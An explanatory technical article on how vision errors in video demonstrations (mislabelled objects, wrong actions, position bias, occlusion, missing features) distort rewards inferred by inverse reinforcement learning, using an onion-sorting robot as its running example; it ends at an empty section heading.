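# How perception errors affect inverse reinforcement learning from video demonstrations

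## What is reward learning from video, and where does perception enter it?

Reward learning from video teaches a robot the goal of a task by showing it recordings of someone doing the task. From the recordings, a program infers a reward function, which gives each situation and action a number for how desirable it is. The robot then learns to collect as much of that reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that infers rewards from behaviour. Most IRL methods assume that the learner has an exact record of what the demonstrator did at every moment. A learner using video has only the output of a vision system, which may mistake a good onion for a blemished one or lose track of a hand.

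Research on this problem repeatedly uses an onion-sorting task. A worker at a conveyor belt picks up an onion, turns it over to look for blemishes, drops it in a bin if it has any and otherwise puts it back on the belt. A depth camera films the worker, and a robot arm has to learn the job from the footage. The main example here is the version in Suresh and Doshi (2022), *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*.

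Researchers want to learn goals from behaviour because people who know how to do a job often cannot program it, and demonstrating it is often easier than engineering it by hand (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, 2018). Writing down a reward can also be hard, because balancing several aims can take a great deal of trial and error. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car that has to match the speed of freeway traffic and also keep its distance from the cars around it.

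A robot could copy the worker's choices without learning a reward, but Arora and Doshi argue that a reward transfers better. A small change in the surroundings can make a copied policy useless, while the reward still describes what the worker was trying to achieve. However, a wrong reward learned from misread footage transfers just as well, so the robot carries the error into new surroundings.

### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

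IRL usually models the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The onion task fits this model as follows.

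| Part of the MDP | In the onion task |
|---|---|
| States (48) | Where the onion is (4 places) × where the hand is (the same 4 places) × the onion's condition (good, bad or unknown) |
| Places | On the conveyor, hovering just above it, in front of the face, in the bin |
| Actions (5) | Claim a new onion, pick it up, inspect it, place it on the conveyor, place it in the bin |
| Reward features (6) | Good onion placed on conveyor; bad onion placed on conveyor; good onion placed in bin; bad onion placed in bin; new onion claimed; onion of unknown condition picked up |

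A policy π is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Its value from a state s is the total reward that someone following it can expect, with later rewards counting for a little less:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, π(s₀)) + γR(s₁, π(s₁)) + γ²R(s₂, π(s₂)) + … ], with s₀ = s.

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1; Suresh and Doshi set it to 0.99. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

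Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward and looks for the policy with the highest value. IRL instead starts from trajectories, which are sequences of state–action pairs (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂), …, and looks for the reward function that best explains them. The standard definition in Arora and Doshi's survey assumes that the learner observes every trajectory perfectly.

To keep the search manageable, many methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

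R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + w_Kφ_K(s, a).

Each φ in the onion task is a yes-or-no test on the state and action, equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no, and each w is a weight for how much that feature matters. Learning the reward means finding the six weights. A conscientious sorter's behaviour should yield positive weights for returning good onions and binning bad ones, and negative weights for the two opposite mistakes. Four of the six features depend on whether the onion is good or bad, and a fifth on whether its condition is unknown. The learner computes them all from labels, so almost the whole reward depends on the part of the vision system that judges onions.

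Even flawless labels would not determine a unique reward function. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. These always include the function that is zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal under it. Doubling all the rewards, or adding the same constant to each, also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A short demonstration adds more ambiguity because it leaves many states unvisited.

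In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that their algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. So a vision error that shifts the inferred reward weights does a robot no practical harm as long as the resulting policy is just as good.

This is also why researchers rarely judge an inferred reward by comparing its numbers with the true ones. Arora and Doshi recommend inverse learning error (ILE), which compares the value of the expert's policy with the value of the learned policy, both computed under the true reward. Suresh and Doshi sum the difference over all states:

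ILE = Σ_s |V^{π_E}(s) − V^{π_L}(s)|,

where π_E is the expert's policy and π_L the learned one. An error of zero means that the learned policy is as good as the expert's, whether or not the two are identical. The catch is that someone has to know the true reward, which confines ILE to controlled tests. Learned behaviour accuracy is a cruder measure that avoids this: it is the percentage of demonstrated state–action pairs on which the learned policy makes the same choice as the expert. It treats all disagreements alike, although a wrong choice in one critical state can ruin a task.

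### How choices become evidence

People do not always take the best action, and a learner that assumed they did would find a single slip impossible to explain. IRL methods often use the Boltzmann choice rule instead, under which the probability of an action grows with the exponential of its value:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(βQ(s, a′)).

The parameter β sets how reliably the expert picks the better action. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. Suppose a worker can only bin a blemished onion or return it to the belt, and binning it is worth 2 more. With β = 0.3, the setting in Suresh and Doshi's experiments, the rule predicts that the worker bins the onion about 65% of the time. With β = 3 it predicts more than 99%. Doubling every reward while halving β changes none of these probabilities, so the size of the learned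 weights can be interpreted only relative to the β the researcher chose.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned observed choices into a probability distribution over reward functions. The learner begins with a prior, which says which rewards are plausible before any evidence comes in, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the demonstration if a given reward were the true one. For one trajectory X of length n the likelihood is

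P(X | R) = Pr(s₁) π(a₁ | s₁; R) × T(s₁, a₁, s₂) π(a₂ | s₂; R) × … × T(s_{n−1}, a_{n−1}, s_n) π(a_n | s_n; R).

Some methods then keep only the most probable reward, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The prior resolves some of the ambiguity described above, but by assumption.

Only the π terms in this product depend on the reward. Each is the probability of an action in a given state, and the learner takes both the action and the state from the trajectory. If the vision system has labelled a bad onion as good, the learner evaluates the probability of binning a good onion instead of a bad one. Rewards that make binning good onions attractive then fit the data better, just as they would if the worker really preferred to do that.

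### One video, from frames to policy

The perception pipeline consists of the vision components that turn video frames into the states and actions the learner uses. In *SA-Net*, Soans, Asali and colleagues (2019) called correct and quick recognition of state–action pairs a crucial prerequisite for learning from observation, and built a neural network to recognize them from a single depth camera. In *MVSA-Net*, Asali, Doshi and Sun (2023) extended the network to several cameras and described the onion pipeline in enough detail to trace a frame through it.

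Three cameras record colour and distance, one from in front of the worker, one from the side and one from above the shoulder. An object detector, YOLOv5, finds the onions in the colour image and classifies each as blemished or unblemished, with a confidence score. Usually several onions are in view, so the program uses a few hand-written rules, rather than a true tracker, to select the one the worker is dealing with. If no detection reaches a confidence of 0.5, the onion's status is "unknown". Otherwise, the program uses the label of an onion within 40 pixels of the worker's hand or, if there is none, the label of the onion nearest the end of the belt.

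The program then combines the results from the three cameras. A blemish may be visible from only one side, so the program marks an onion as blemished if any camera finds a blemish. As a result, a single false detection is enough to mark a good onion as blemished, while a blemished onion passes as good only if every camera misses the blemish.

Meanwhile a neural network assigns the onion and the hand to one of four regions of the scene. A single moment is enough for that. Recognising the action takes more, since a hand holding an onion in front of the worker's face could be arriving, inspecting or about to leave, and the network therefore looks at the current frame together with the four before it. For one example frame the correct output is: hand in front, onion in front, unblemished, action "inspect". (Asali and colleagues use four action labels, without a separate one for picking up, where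 Suresh and Doshi use five. The vocabulary is the designer's choice, and the learner cannot represent a distinction that the vocabulary lacks.)

For each label, the network computes a probability for every option but passes on only the most likely option, discarding the probabilities. An onion it judged good with a confidence of 0.51 therefore looks the same in the trajectory as one it judged good with a confidence of 0.99.

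The labelled pairs go to the IRL algorithm, which has no access to the video. Suresh and Doshi recorded 12 demonstrations of about 135 pairs each, so the algorithm had to learn the six weights from about 1,600 pairs. Solving the MDP with those weights gives a policy, and motion planners turn the policy's abstract actions, such as "place onion in the bin", into arm movements.

In their experiment, the robot also used YOLO to locate the onions while it sorted them. Detection errors could therefore affect both how the robot learned what the worker wanted and how it acted on what it had learned. A robot that bins good onions may have inferred the wrong reward, or it may have inferred the right one and misjudged the onion in its gripper, and the count of badly sorted onions does not show which happened.

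### When perception moves closer to the reward

Asali and Doshi (2024), in *Visual IRL for Human-Like Robotic Manipulation*, returned to onion sorting without the custom state–action recogniser. Their state combines the three-dimensional positions of the hand and the onion with the predicted onion label, and an action is the change in the hand's position from one moment to the next. Because positions are no longer sorted into discrete regions, the system can't choose the wrong region, but it can still mislabel an onion as good or bad. An error in the hand's position in a single frame also distorts two actions. If the system places the hand too far to the left, the movement into that frame appears too far left and the movement out of it too far right. When the detector loses the onion, a second network estimates its position from where it last was and how the hand has moved, and the learner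 receives this estimate in the same format as a measurement.

A program can learn a reward from video without object labels. In *Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Visual Demonstrations*, Das, Bechtle and colleagues (2020) trained a network without human annotation to pick out keypoints, the places in an image that vary most across the training footage. Their program learned a cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) that penalises the distance between the current keypoints and those in a goal image. The learned weights determine how much each keypoint's horizontal and vertical position matters. The network had no definition of an object, and in one experiment one of the four keypoints stayed fixed in the background. The network can select the wrong points or misplace them, and there are no object names to check its output against.

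A progress reward is a learned score that rises as a frame looks closer to the completion of the task. The model computes this score directly from the frame, so perception happens inside the reward model. In the onion pipeline, an engineer can open the trajectory, find where a good onion was labelled bad, and correct the label before the learner uses it. A progress reward has no such intermediate record, so if glare on the belt makes a half-finished job look done, the only output is a score that is too high. Mistakes in a labelled demonstration affect learning once, when the learner infers the weights, whereas a reward model that scores frames interprets new images throughout the robot's training. Some of those images show situations that no demonstrator ever produced, and each misreading gives the robot the wrong reward.

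### Three things called noise

The literature on IRL uses "noise" for at least three different problems. Suppose the trajectory contains the entry "good onion, placed in bin".

The worker may have moved a hand to the wrong place or stopped paying attention, which puts noise in the expert's actions. The Boltzmann rule allows for some of this noise, and several methods that Suresh and Doshi review go further. Robust Bayesian IRL (2014) adds a hidden variable for how reliable each action was.

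Or the worker may have mistaken a shadow for a blemish and binned the onion on purpose, which was the right action given what they believed. Choi and Kim's 2011 extension of IRL handles this case by modeling the expert as acting on beliefs about a state they cannot fully see, which makes the problem a partially observable MDP. The method needs either the expert's policy or the sequence of the expert's own observations, from which the learner can reconstruct those beliefs.

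The remaining possibility is that the onion was blemished, the worker saw the blemish and correctly binned it, and the camera system misclassified the onion. Perception error in a video demonstration means that the learner misread an expert who saw clearly and acted well. Suresh and Doshi assume that their sorters observe the state perfectly. This is a simplification, since a person checking onions at speed presumably misjudges a few, but it isolates the error that comes from the learner.

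The boundary can blur even within one label. In Suresh and Doshi's model, an onion is "unknown" until the worker has inspected it, so the label describes what the worker knows. Under the rules of Asali and colleagues, an onion is "unknown" when no detection is confident enough, so the pipeline may still give it that label after the worker has inspected it and knows its condition.

Arora and Doshi formally define the learner's problem and call it IRL with imperfect perception. The learner knows the expert's MDP except for the reward. It receives N demonstrated trajectories of pairs (s, a), where s belongs to Obs(S) and a to Obs(A), the subsets of states and actions that it observes. Either some pairs in a trajectory are missing, or some observed pairs differ from those the expert demonstrated. The learner must still find the reward function that best explains the expert's behaviour.

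The definition covers both occlusion, where the camera cannot see part of the demonstration, for instance because a colleague has walked past, and wrong labels. Occlusion is easier to notice because it leaves a gap in the record. If an onion is wrongly labelled "bad", the trajectory looks as complete as a correct one, because "bad" is a valid value. The definition does not specify how the observed pairs relate to the true ones. An observation model supplies this relation as the probability of each vision output given the true state and action, but building one requires knowing or estimating how often the vision system errs, and in which direction.

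## How often do vision systems misread a demonstration, and in what ways?

In the onion-sorting experiment, Suresh and Doshi estimated the combined error of their vision system at roughly 30%. They attribute this to the YOLO detector, which sometimes misclassified onions when the lighting changed, and to SA-Net, the network that turns frames into states, which sometimes identified the wrong state. If 30% is the share of state–action pairs that are wrong, a demonstration of 135 pairs contains about 40 wrong ones. Occlusion removed an average of only four states per demonstration.

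The harm from a 30% error rate depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Suppose the detector mislabels a blemished onion in 30% of frames, independently from one frame to the next. A majority vote over 5 frames is then wrong 16% of the time, and a vote over 25 frames less than 2% of the time. Averaging removes most of this random error. Now suppose instead that 30% of blemished onions lie in a shadow that hides the blemish. The detector labels those onions good in every frame, so a vote over 25 frames is wrong as often as a single frame. This systematic error repeats in the same direction however much footage the learner has. Suresh and Doshi report only one overall figure, which is consistent with either case.

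### What each mistake does to the record

The table groups common mistakes by how they appear in the learner's data. The last column is a judgement based on how each mistake arises, and most mistakes can fall into either category.

| Mistake | What the learner's data contain | Random or systematic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | A good onion with the label "bad" | Systematic if lighting or camera angle causes it; random if the detector is near its confidence threshold |
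| Missed object | An onion of "unknown" condition, or no state at all | Random for brief dropouts; systematic for small or half-hidden objects |
| Swapped identity | The neighbouring onion's condition, attached to the one in the hand | Comes in runs that last until the tracker recovers |
| Shifted position | A hand "hovering" over the belt when it is really in front of the face | Random for jitter; systematic if the program has the object's size or the camera's position wrong |
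| Occlusion | A gap, or a guess that fills it | Random for passers-by; systematic for the worker's own hands |
| Shifted boundary | A few pairs with the action before or after the true one | Random, unless one kind of transition always comes out early or late |
| One step cut into many | Extra steps that nobody performed | Mostly random |
| Missed step | A sequence with a step left out | Systematic, because short steps are the ones that vanish |
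| Wrong order | The right steps in a false sequence | Systematic if two actions look alike in single frames |

A passer-by blocks the camera at moments unrelated to the task. But the worker's own hand covers the onion while picking it up and placing it, so the resulting gaps cluster around those actions. Four of the six reward features in the onion task describe placing an onion somewhere.

### SA-Net in the laboratory and on live robots

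The onion experiment later used SA-Net to watch people, but Soans and colleagues tested it on footage of robots in two tasks. In the first, two small wheeled robots patrolled a hallway while a third watched them. In the second, a camera filmed a robot arm sorting two types of object. For the arm, the network outputs five values per frame: three grid coordinates, an orientation and an action.

In cross-validation, which tests the network on held-out frames from the same collection as its training frames, each output was correct 95% to 99% of the time. When Soans and colleagues ran the trained network live and checked its predictions by hand, accuracy on the arm task fell to between 88% and 91% per output. An IRL learner needs all five outputs to be right in the same frame. If the mistakes were independent, only about 57% of live frames would be entirely correct. The true share is probably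 higher, because the outputs rely on shared image features and are likely to fail together, but it cannot exceed 88%, the accuracy of the weakest output. A combined error of 30% in the onion system is therefore unsurprising.

The hallway tests examined distraction and occlusion separately. Boxes in the same colour as the robots' markers, a person in a similar-coloured shirt and dim light had little effect on accuracy, which stayed between 93% and 97%. Covering about half of each robot with a cardboard box or a white cloth reduced accuracy to between 45% and 64%. With the robots partly covered, the network identified the correct action out of four only 46% of the time.

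Soans and colleagues also removed parts of the network to see which outputs got worse. Without the two preceding frames, the network still located the robots well but got only 79% of actions right. Without the object detector that crops the image to the robot, action accuracy was 34% and orientation accuracy was 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four directions. A detector failure can therefore make several labels wrong at once.

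Better recognition helped the learner in this case. The learner was a robot that watched patrollers, inferred their preferences by IRL, and then tried to slip past them. Averaged over 30 attempts with each method, it succeeded 63% of the time with SA-Net and 44% with an older method that tracked a coloured marker on each robot.

### Measuring how well a program finds the steps

Action segmentation divides a video into stretches of time, each labelled with the action it shows. The simplest score is frame accuracy, the percentage of frames labelled correctly. *Combining Boundary Supervision and Segment-Level Regularization for Fine-Grained Action Segmentation* (2026) points out that this score favours long segments and under-penalises splitting one step into many.

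Other scores compare whole segments. Intersection over union (IoU) is the time that a predicted segment and a true one share, divided by the total time that the two cover together. For segmental F1, a predicted segment is correct if it has the right label and its IoU with a true segment reaches a threshold, usually 10%, 25% or 50%. Each true segment can count only once. Precision P is the share of predicted segments that are correct, and recall R is the share of true segments that the program found. Then

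F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The edit score compares the order of the labels and ignores their durations. To calculate it, researchers count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the predicted sequence into the true one, divide by the length of the longer sequence and subtract the result from 1. They usually report both the edit score and F1 out of 100. *Towards Generalizing Temporal Action Segmentation to Unseen Views* (Bahrami, Zatsarynna and colleagues, 2025) describes F1 as the measure considered most reliable.

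Suppose a worker spends 5 frames picking up an onion, 90 inspecting it and 5 placing it in the bin. Five possible outputs score as follows, with F1 at the 50% threshold (F1@50).

| Program's output, with frames per step | Mistake | Frame accuracy | Edit score | F1@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up 8, inspect 87, bin 5 | Shifted boundary | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Pick up 5, inspect 28, bin 2, inspect 30, bin 2, inspect 28, bin 5 | One step cut into many | 96 | 43 | 40 |
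| Inspect 95, bin 5 | Missed step | 95 | 67 | 80 |
| Pick up 5, inspect 90, conveyor 5 | Wrong final action | 95 | 67 | 67 |
| Bin 5, inspect 90, pick up 5 | Wrong order | 90 | 33 | 33 |

The last output gets 90% of the frames right, but it describes a worker who bins an onion, inspects it and then picks it up. The edit score and F1 both reflect this error.

However, they do not weigh mistakes by their effect on the reward. The output ending in "conveyor" scores well above the one that cuts the inspection into pieces, even though it reverses the worker's verdict on the onion. Someone could repair the cut-up sequence by deleting any step shorter than three frames, but the "conveyor" output has no such sign of error.

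### How accurate action segmentation is now

Two systems from 2025 have some of the highest published scores. *End-to-End Action Segmentation Transformer* (Wang and Todorovic, 2025) introduced EAST, which first detects likely actions in a version of the video with fewer frames and then labels every frame. *Dual-Stream Alignment for Action Segmentation* (Gammulle, Fookes and colleagues, 2025) introduced DSA-Net, which learns features of frames and of whole actions in parallel. Gammulle and colleagues claim the best results on all four of their benchmarks, but their comparison leaves out EAST, which scores higher on Breakfast. For each benchmark, the table shows the system with the higher average, or the only one of the two tested.

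| Benchmark | What it shows | System | Frame accuracy | Edit score | F1@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTEA | Kitchen tasks, head-mounted camera | EAST | 87.1 | 95.4 | 91.7 |
| 50Salads | Salad preparation, camera overhead | DSA-Net | 91.3 | 88.8 | 87.1 |
| Breakfast | Ten breakfast activities | EAST | 81.7 | 83.3 | 71.4 |
| EgoProceL | Varied tasks, including furniture assembly and car repair | DSA-Net | 79.0 | 78.3 | 62.1 |
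| Assembly101 | Assembling and disassembling toy vehicles | EAST | 48.4 | 39.9 | 32.8 |

Of these benchmarks, Assembly101 is the closest to factory work, and EAST mislabels more than half of the frames in it. Assembly101 has 202 action classes, many of which differ only in which part the person is handling, while Breakfast has 48. EAST's F1@50 on Assembly101 was still about 10 points higher than the best earlier result in its comparison.

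The published examples contain most of the timing errors listed above. In a Breakfast video, DSA-Net was slightly early in marking the change from frying a pancake to taking a plate, and slightly late in marking the change from spooning flour to pouring milk. In a salad video, it briefly labelled lettuce-cutting as tomato-cutting before correcting itself. EAST missed a brief action in an assembly video and started another too early, though Wang and Todorovic say both cases are ambiguous even to a person watching the footage. Some of the measured error therefore comes from boundaries that human annotators could reasonably disagree on.

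Programs that learn without labelled examples can also merge steps. *FIS-OT* (2026) gives an example in which ASOT, an earlier unsupervised method, produced one long segment for a series of short assembly steps. A learner given that output would receive the steps as one.

These benchmark scores apply to test videos that resemble the training videos. Bahrami and colleagues trained a standard model on video from six of the fixed cameras in Assembly101. Its F1@50 was 31.1 for those cameras, 11.7 for two new fixed cameras and 6.3 for first-person cameras. They then trained the model to represent the same action similarly from every angle, which raised the two lower scores only to 13.2 and 9.7.

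In the same test on IkeaASM, a furniture-assembly benchmark with 33 actions, the score fell much less, from 47.1 to 44.2. The model used general-purpose image features with no fine-tuning on the benchmark, but with the same features the Assembly101 score still fell from 21.3 to 10.0 on the new fixed cameras, so the features alone don't explain the difference. The number of actions and the distance between camera positions probably matter more. If a factory's camera were in a position absent from the training data, the errors would be systematic, because every demonstration filmed from there would be misread in the same ways.

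A general vision-language model, trained on images and text, might avoid the need for labelled footage of each new task, but the results so far are weak. In *Exploring Vision-Language Models for Open-Vocabulary Zero-Shot Action Segmentation* (2026), the best configuration in one comparison on kitchen videos recovered part of the order of the steps (an edit score of 51.1) but very little of their timing (an F1@50 of 5.4).

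### Where an object is, and which way it is turned

To copy a precise movement, such as pouring from a jug, a robot needs the jug's 6D pose, meaning its position along and rotation about three axes. In *6D Object Pose Tracking in Internet Videos for Robotic Manipulation*, Ponimatkin, Cífka and colleagues (2025) extracted poses from ordinary online videos, where no 3D model of the object on screen is available. Their program finds a similar object in a large database of 3D models and rotates it until its image features best match the frame. It estimates the object's size from a predicted depth map and a list of typical sizes generated by GPT-4. A point tracker then follows the object's surface from frame to frame and smooths the result.

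On YCB-V, a benchmark of household objects in cluttered scenes, the program achieved an average recall of 49.9%, compared with 43.0% for the best competitor. Average recall is the share of objects whose pose error stays below a threshold, averaged over several thresholds and error measures. With exact 3D models and sizes instead of estimated ones, the program reached 62.9%. The gap was much wider on the one measure that depends on true size, where recall was 18.5% with the estimates and 46.0% with the exact values.

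A wrong size causes systematic position errors. The program calculates an object's distance from the camera as roughly

distance = focal length × assumed width / width in the image.

If a vision system mistakes an 8-centimetre mug for a 16-centimetre one, it places the mug twice as far away in every frame. The mug's path keeps its shape, so nothing in the footage looks wrong, but a robot reaching for the estimated position would miss.

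Ponimatkin and colleagues also tested the program on 32 online videos with 6,947 frames. Its rotation error was 1.2, against 6.8 for MegaPose, the best earlier method on that measure. The point tracker accounted for part of the gain, since the error without it was 1.7. The reference poses are approximate, because an annotator made them by aligning a similar model to each frame by eye. The test also measured changes in position as they appear in the image, so it was largely insensitive to errors in size.

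Occlusion by hands remains the least tested problem. In YCB-V, objects partly block one another, and Soans and colleagues used boxes and cloth. Ponimatkin and colleagues found that tracking reduced errors in partly occluded frames, but they warn that choosing a model and estimating its size may fail when much of the object is hidden. A hand is harder to handle than a cardboard box because it moves with the object. If tracked points slip from the jug onto the fingers, the program can lose the jug's tilt but still output a smooth, plausible path. During onion inspection, a blemish under the worker's fingers stays hidden until the worker turns the onion.

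## How does a mislabelled object or action change the inferred reward?

If a detector mislabels 30% of onions, a learner can conclude that a careful worker wants blemished onions back on the belt. Whether this happens depends largely on how rare blemished onions are, as a constructed example shows.

### Wrong labels on objects

Suppose a share p of the onions is blemished and the worker sorts perfectly. The detector flips each onion's label with probability e, regardless of what the worker does with the onion. The learner treats the labels as correct.

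The onions with the label "blemished" are then a mixture. Some are blemished onions that the detector got right, a share p(1 − e) of all onions, and the worker bins them. The rest are good onions that it got wrong, a share (1 − p)e, and the worker returns them to the belt. The learner therefore sees the worker bin "blemished" onions with probability

b = p(1 − e) / [p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e].

With p = 0.5 and e = 0.3, b is 70%. With p = 0.1 and the same detector, b is only 21%, because most of the onions labelled "blemished" are good.

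The Boltzmann rule turns these percentages into rewards. For a single choice between two actions, β times the difference in reward equals the log-odds, ln(b / (1 − b)). With β = 1 and p = 0.5, the learner infers that binning a "blemished" onion is worth 0.85 more than returning it, a weaker form of the worker's preference. With p = 0.1, it infers that binning is worth 1.35 less, which reverses the preference.

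Substituting the formula for b gives

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(e / (1 − e)).

The two terms cancel when e = p. So if fewer than half the onions are blemished, the inferred preference reverses when the error rate exceeds the share of blemished onions. The table shows b for several combinations, and any value below 50% means a reversed preference.

| Share of onions blemished | e = 5% | e = 10% | e = 20% | e = 30% |
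|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 30% | 89% | 79% | 63% | 50% |
| 10% | 68% | 50% | 31% | 21% |
| 5% | 50% | 32% | 17% | 11% |

The 30% error that Suresh and Doshi estimated for their system combines several kinds of mistake, so the last column does not apply to it directly. But a detector with a 10% error rate, which would be considered good in many settings, would still reverse the inferred preference on a belt with 5% blemished onions.

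More demonstrations do not help, because they only make the 21% estimate more precise. The flips are random, but averaging reduces their effect only if it happens before the learner uses the label. With p = 0.1, a majority vote over five frames of the same onion cuts e from 30% to 16% if the errors are independent. This raises b only to 36%, so the preference is still reversed. With 25 frames, b reaches 86%.

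Real detectors rarely miss blemishes and raise false alarms at the same rate. If a share p of onions are blemished, and a detector misses a share m of those and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones, the inferred preference reverses when (1 − p)f is larger than p(1 − m). When blemishes are rare, false alarms distort the inferred preference more than misses do, because there are many more good onions to flag.

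This matters for the three-camera pipeline of Asali and colleagues, which marks an onion as blemished if any camera finds a blemish. Suppose each camera misses 30% of blemishes and raises a false alarm on 5% of good onions. If 10% of onions are blemished (p = 0.1), then 61% of the onions one camera marks as blemished really are (b = 61%). Three such cameras with independent errors together miss only 3% of blemishes, but they raise a false alarm on 14% of good onions. This lowers b to 43%, which would turn a correct inference into a reversed one.

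A learner that knew the detector's error rates could use an observation model to infer the worker's real choices. Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, used such a model to learn about a patrolling robot from the sound of its movements.

### Wrong labels on actions

Now suppose the onion labels are correct, but the action recogniser confuses "place in the bin" with "place on the conveyor" with probability e. In the learner's data, the worker then bins a blemished onion with probability 1 − e, or 70% at e = 0.3, however rare blemished onions are. The inferred preference for binning them weakens, but it reverses only if the recogniser is wrong more than half the time.

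A wrong onion label moves an entry into a different state, where mislabelled entries may outnumber correct ones, while a wrong action label leaves the entry in its own state. Action errors can still reverse a preference if they are mostly in the same direction. For example, if the rim of the bin hides the worker's hand and the recogniser therefore labels 60% of bin placements as conveyor placements, the worker will seem to prefer returning blemished onions to the conveyor.

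A mislabelled placement often conflicts with what is recorded next, as when the worker is recorded placing an onion on the conveyor but the onion then appears in the bin. The standard likelihood makes no use of this mismatch, because its transition terms do not depend on the reward.

Some methods are sensitive even to a single wrong action. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers learners that estimate the expert's policy and the transition probabilities from data, then look for all the rewards that fit. For every reward r that fits the true behaviour, some reward r̂ that fits the estimates satisfies

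|r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)| ≤ ζ · 1[π_E(a|s) = 0] · 1[π̂_E(a|s) > 0] + γ Σ_s′ |V(s′)(P(s′|s, a) − P̂(s′|s, a))|.

Each 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The ζ term therefore applies in full if the record contains, even once, an action that the expert never takes in that state. A single mislabelled frame can introduce such an action, which a correct recording never contains. A learner that uses the Boltzmann rule is less sensitive to this error because it can treat the frame as a mistake by the expert.

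Errors in estimating how often the expert takes each action can also grow when the reward is inferred. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves an upper bound in which the error in the estimated policy is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) and by coefficients for how well the data cover the states. The first factor is 100 when γ = 0.99, but the actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

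### A goal in slightly the wrong place

Position errors affect the inferred reward differently from label errors. Suppose the worker always sets onions down at the same point, and the learner assumes a reward equal to minus the squared distance from an unknown goal. The best-fitting goal is then the average of the recorded endpoints. Suppose also that each recorded endpoint has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, and that a badly calibrated camera shifts them all 2 centimetres to the left.

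The random part of the error in the inferred goal is about 0.9 centimetres after 12 demonstrations and 0.3 centimetres after 100. The shift remains 2 centimetres however many demonstrations there are.

Random errors cancel here because the learner needs only an average, but they no longer cancel when it has to learn how the worker's actions depend on position. This also happens in inverse optimal control, the control-theory counterpart of IRL. In *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025) note that measurement noise in the recorded states and actions generally biases the usual least-squares estimate of the objective, even when the noise averages zero. They add that this estimate has worked well in practice when the noise is small.

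A simple case gives a sense of the size. Suppose the worker's hand moves at a speed proportional to its distance from the goal, and the learner estimates the proportion from noisy distances. The fitted value is the true one multiplied by

variance of the true distance / (variance of the true distance + variance of the error).

If the standard deviation is 10 centimetres for the true distance and 5 for the error, the learner recovers only 80% of the true weight on distance. It underestimates how much the worker cares about distance, and more footage doesn't correct this.

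Noise can also hide the effect of a physical barrier. Suppose a guard rail stops the worker's hand 20 centimetres above the belt. Standard methods account for a barrier only when the hand is exactly against it, and Rickenbach and colleagues note that noisy measurements have zero probability of landing exactly there. The learner then ignores the rail and may infer that the worker likes to keep their hand at 20 centimetres. Rickenbach and colleagues got better estimates from noisy demonstrations of three simulated systems when they replaced the hard limits with penalties.

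### Objects the camera never detects

An object that the vision system never detects leaves no wrong label to correct, but it still influences what the worker does. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors prescribe Treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B to the rest. If the dataset leaves out blood pressure, IRL might infer that Treatment B has the higher reward and that a quarter of the doctors acted suboptimally.

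A camera with resolution too low to show blemishes would have the same effect on the onion task. If a tenth of the onions were blemished, the learner would infer that the worker prefers to return onions to the belt and makes a mistake 10% of the time.

The learner may also attribute the missing object's effect to something it can see. Suppose half the onions are blemished, and 80% of the blemished onions are small but only 20% of the unblemished ones are. A learner that can see size but not blemishes finds that the worker bins 80% of small onions, and infers that the worker dislikes small onions. Size acts as a blemish detector with a 20% error rate, so the formula for b applies unchanged. The robot will do fairly well until it gets a delivery of small, unblemished onions, all of which it will bin.

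Statisticians call this problem omitted-variable bias. It is hard to avoid in IRL because the features a designer chooses inevitably miss some of what the expert cared about (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

When an object is missing from the record, the expert sometimes appears to act differently in the same situation. Benac and colleagues use such inconsistencies to estimate how much information is missing. Their algorithm first finds the one reward function that best explains all the recorded behaviour. It then keeps that reward fixed and, for each episode, looks for the smallest adjustments to it that make the expert's actions look nearly optimal. Large adjustments suggest that the expert could see something the record lacks.

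The method assumes that the expert acts well, since carelessness would produce the same inconsistencies. It does not identify what is missing, and it also fails when a recorded feature closely tracks the missing one. If every blemished onion were small and every good one large, the record would be perfectly consistent, but the learner would still have the wrong reward.

Detection errors can also change which options the learner thinks the worker had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a person who cannot judge a cheaper package on its merits. A robot that doesn't realise this will learn that the person values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

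A vision system could create the same mismatch by reporting an onion that isn't there. The learner would count it as an onion that the worker saw and passed over. If the system misses an onion that the worker passed over, the learner loses some evidence about the worker's dislikes, which is usually less harmful than gaining false evidence.

### Small errors in the model of the expert

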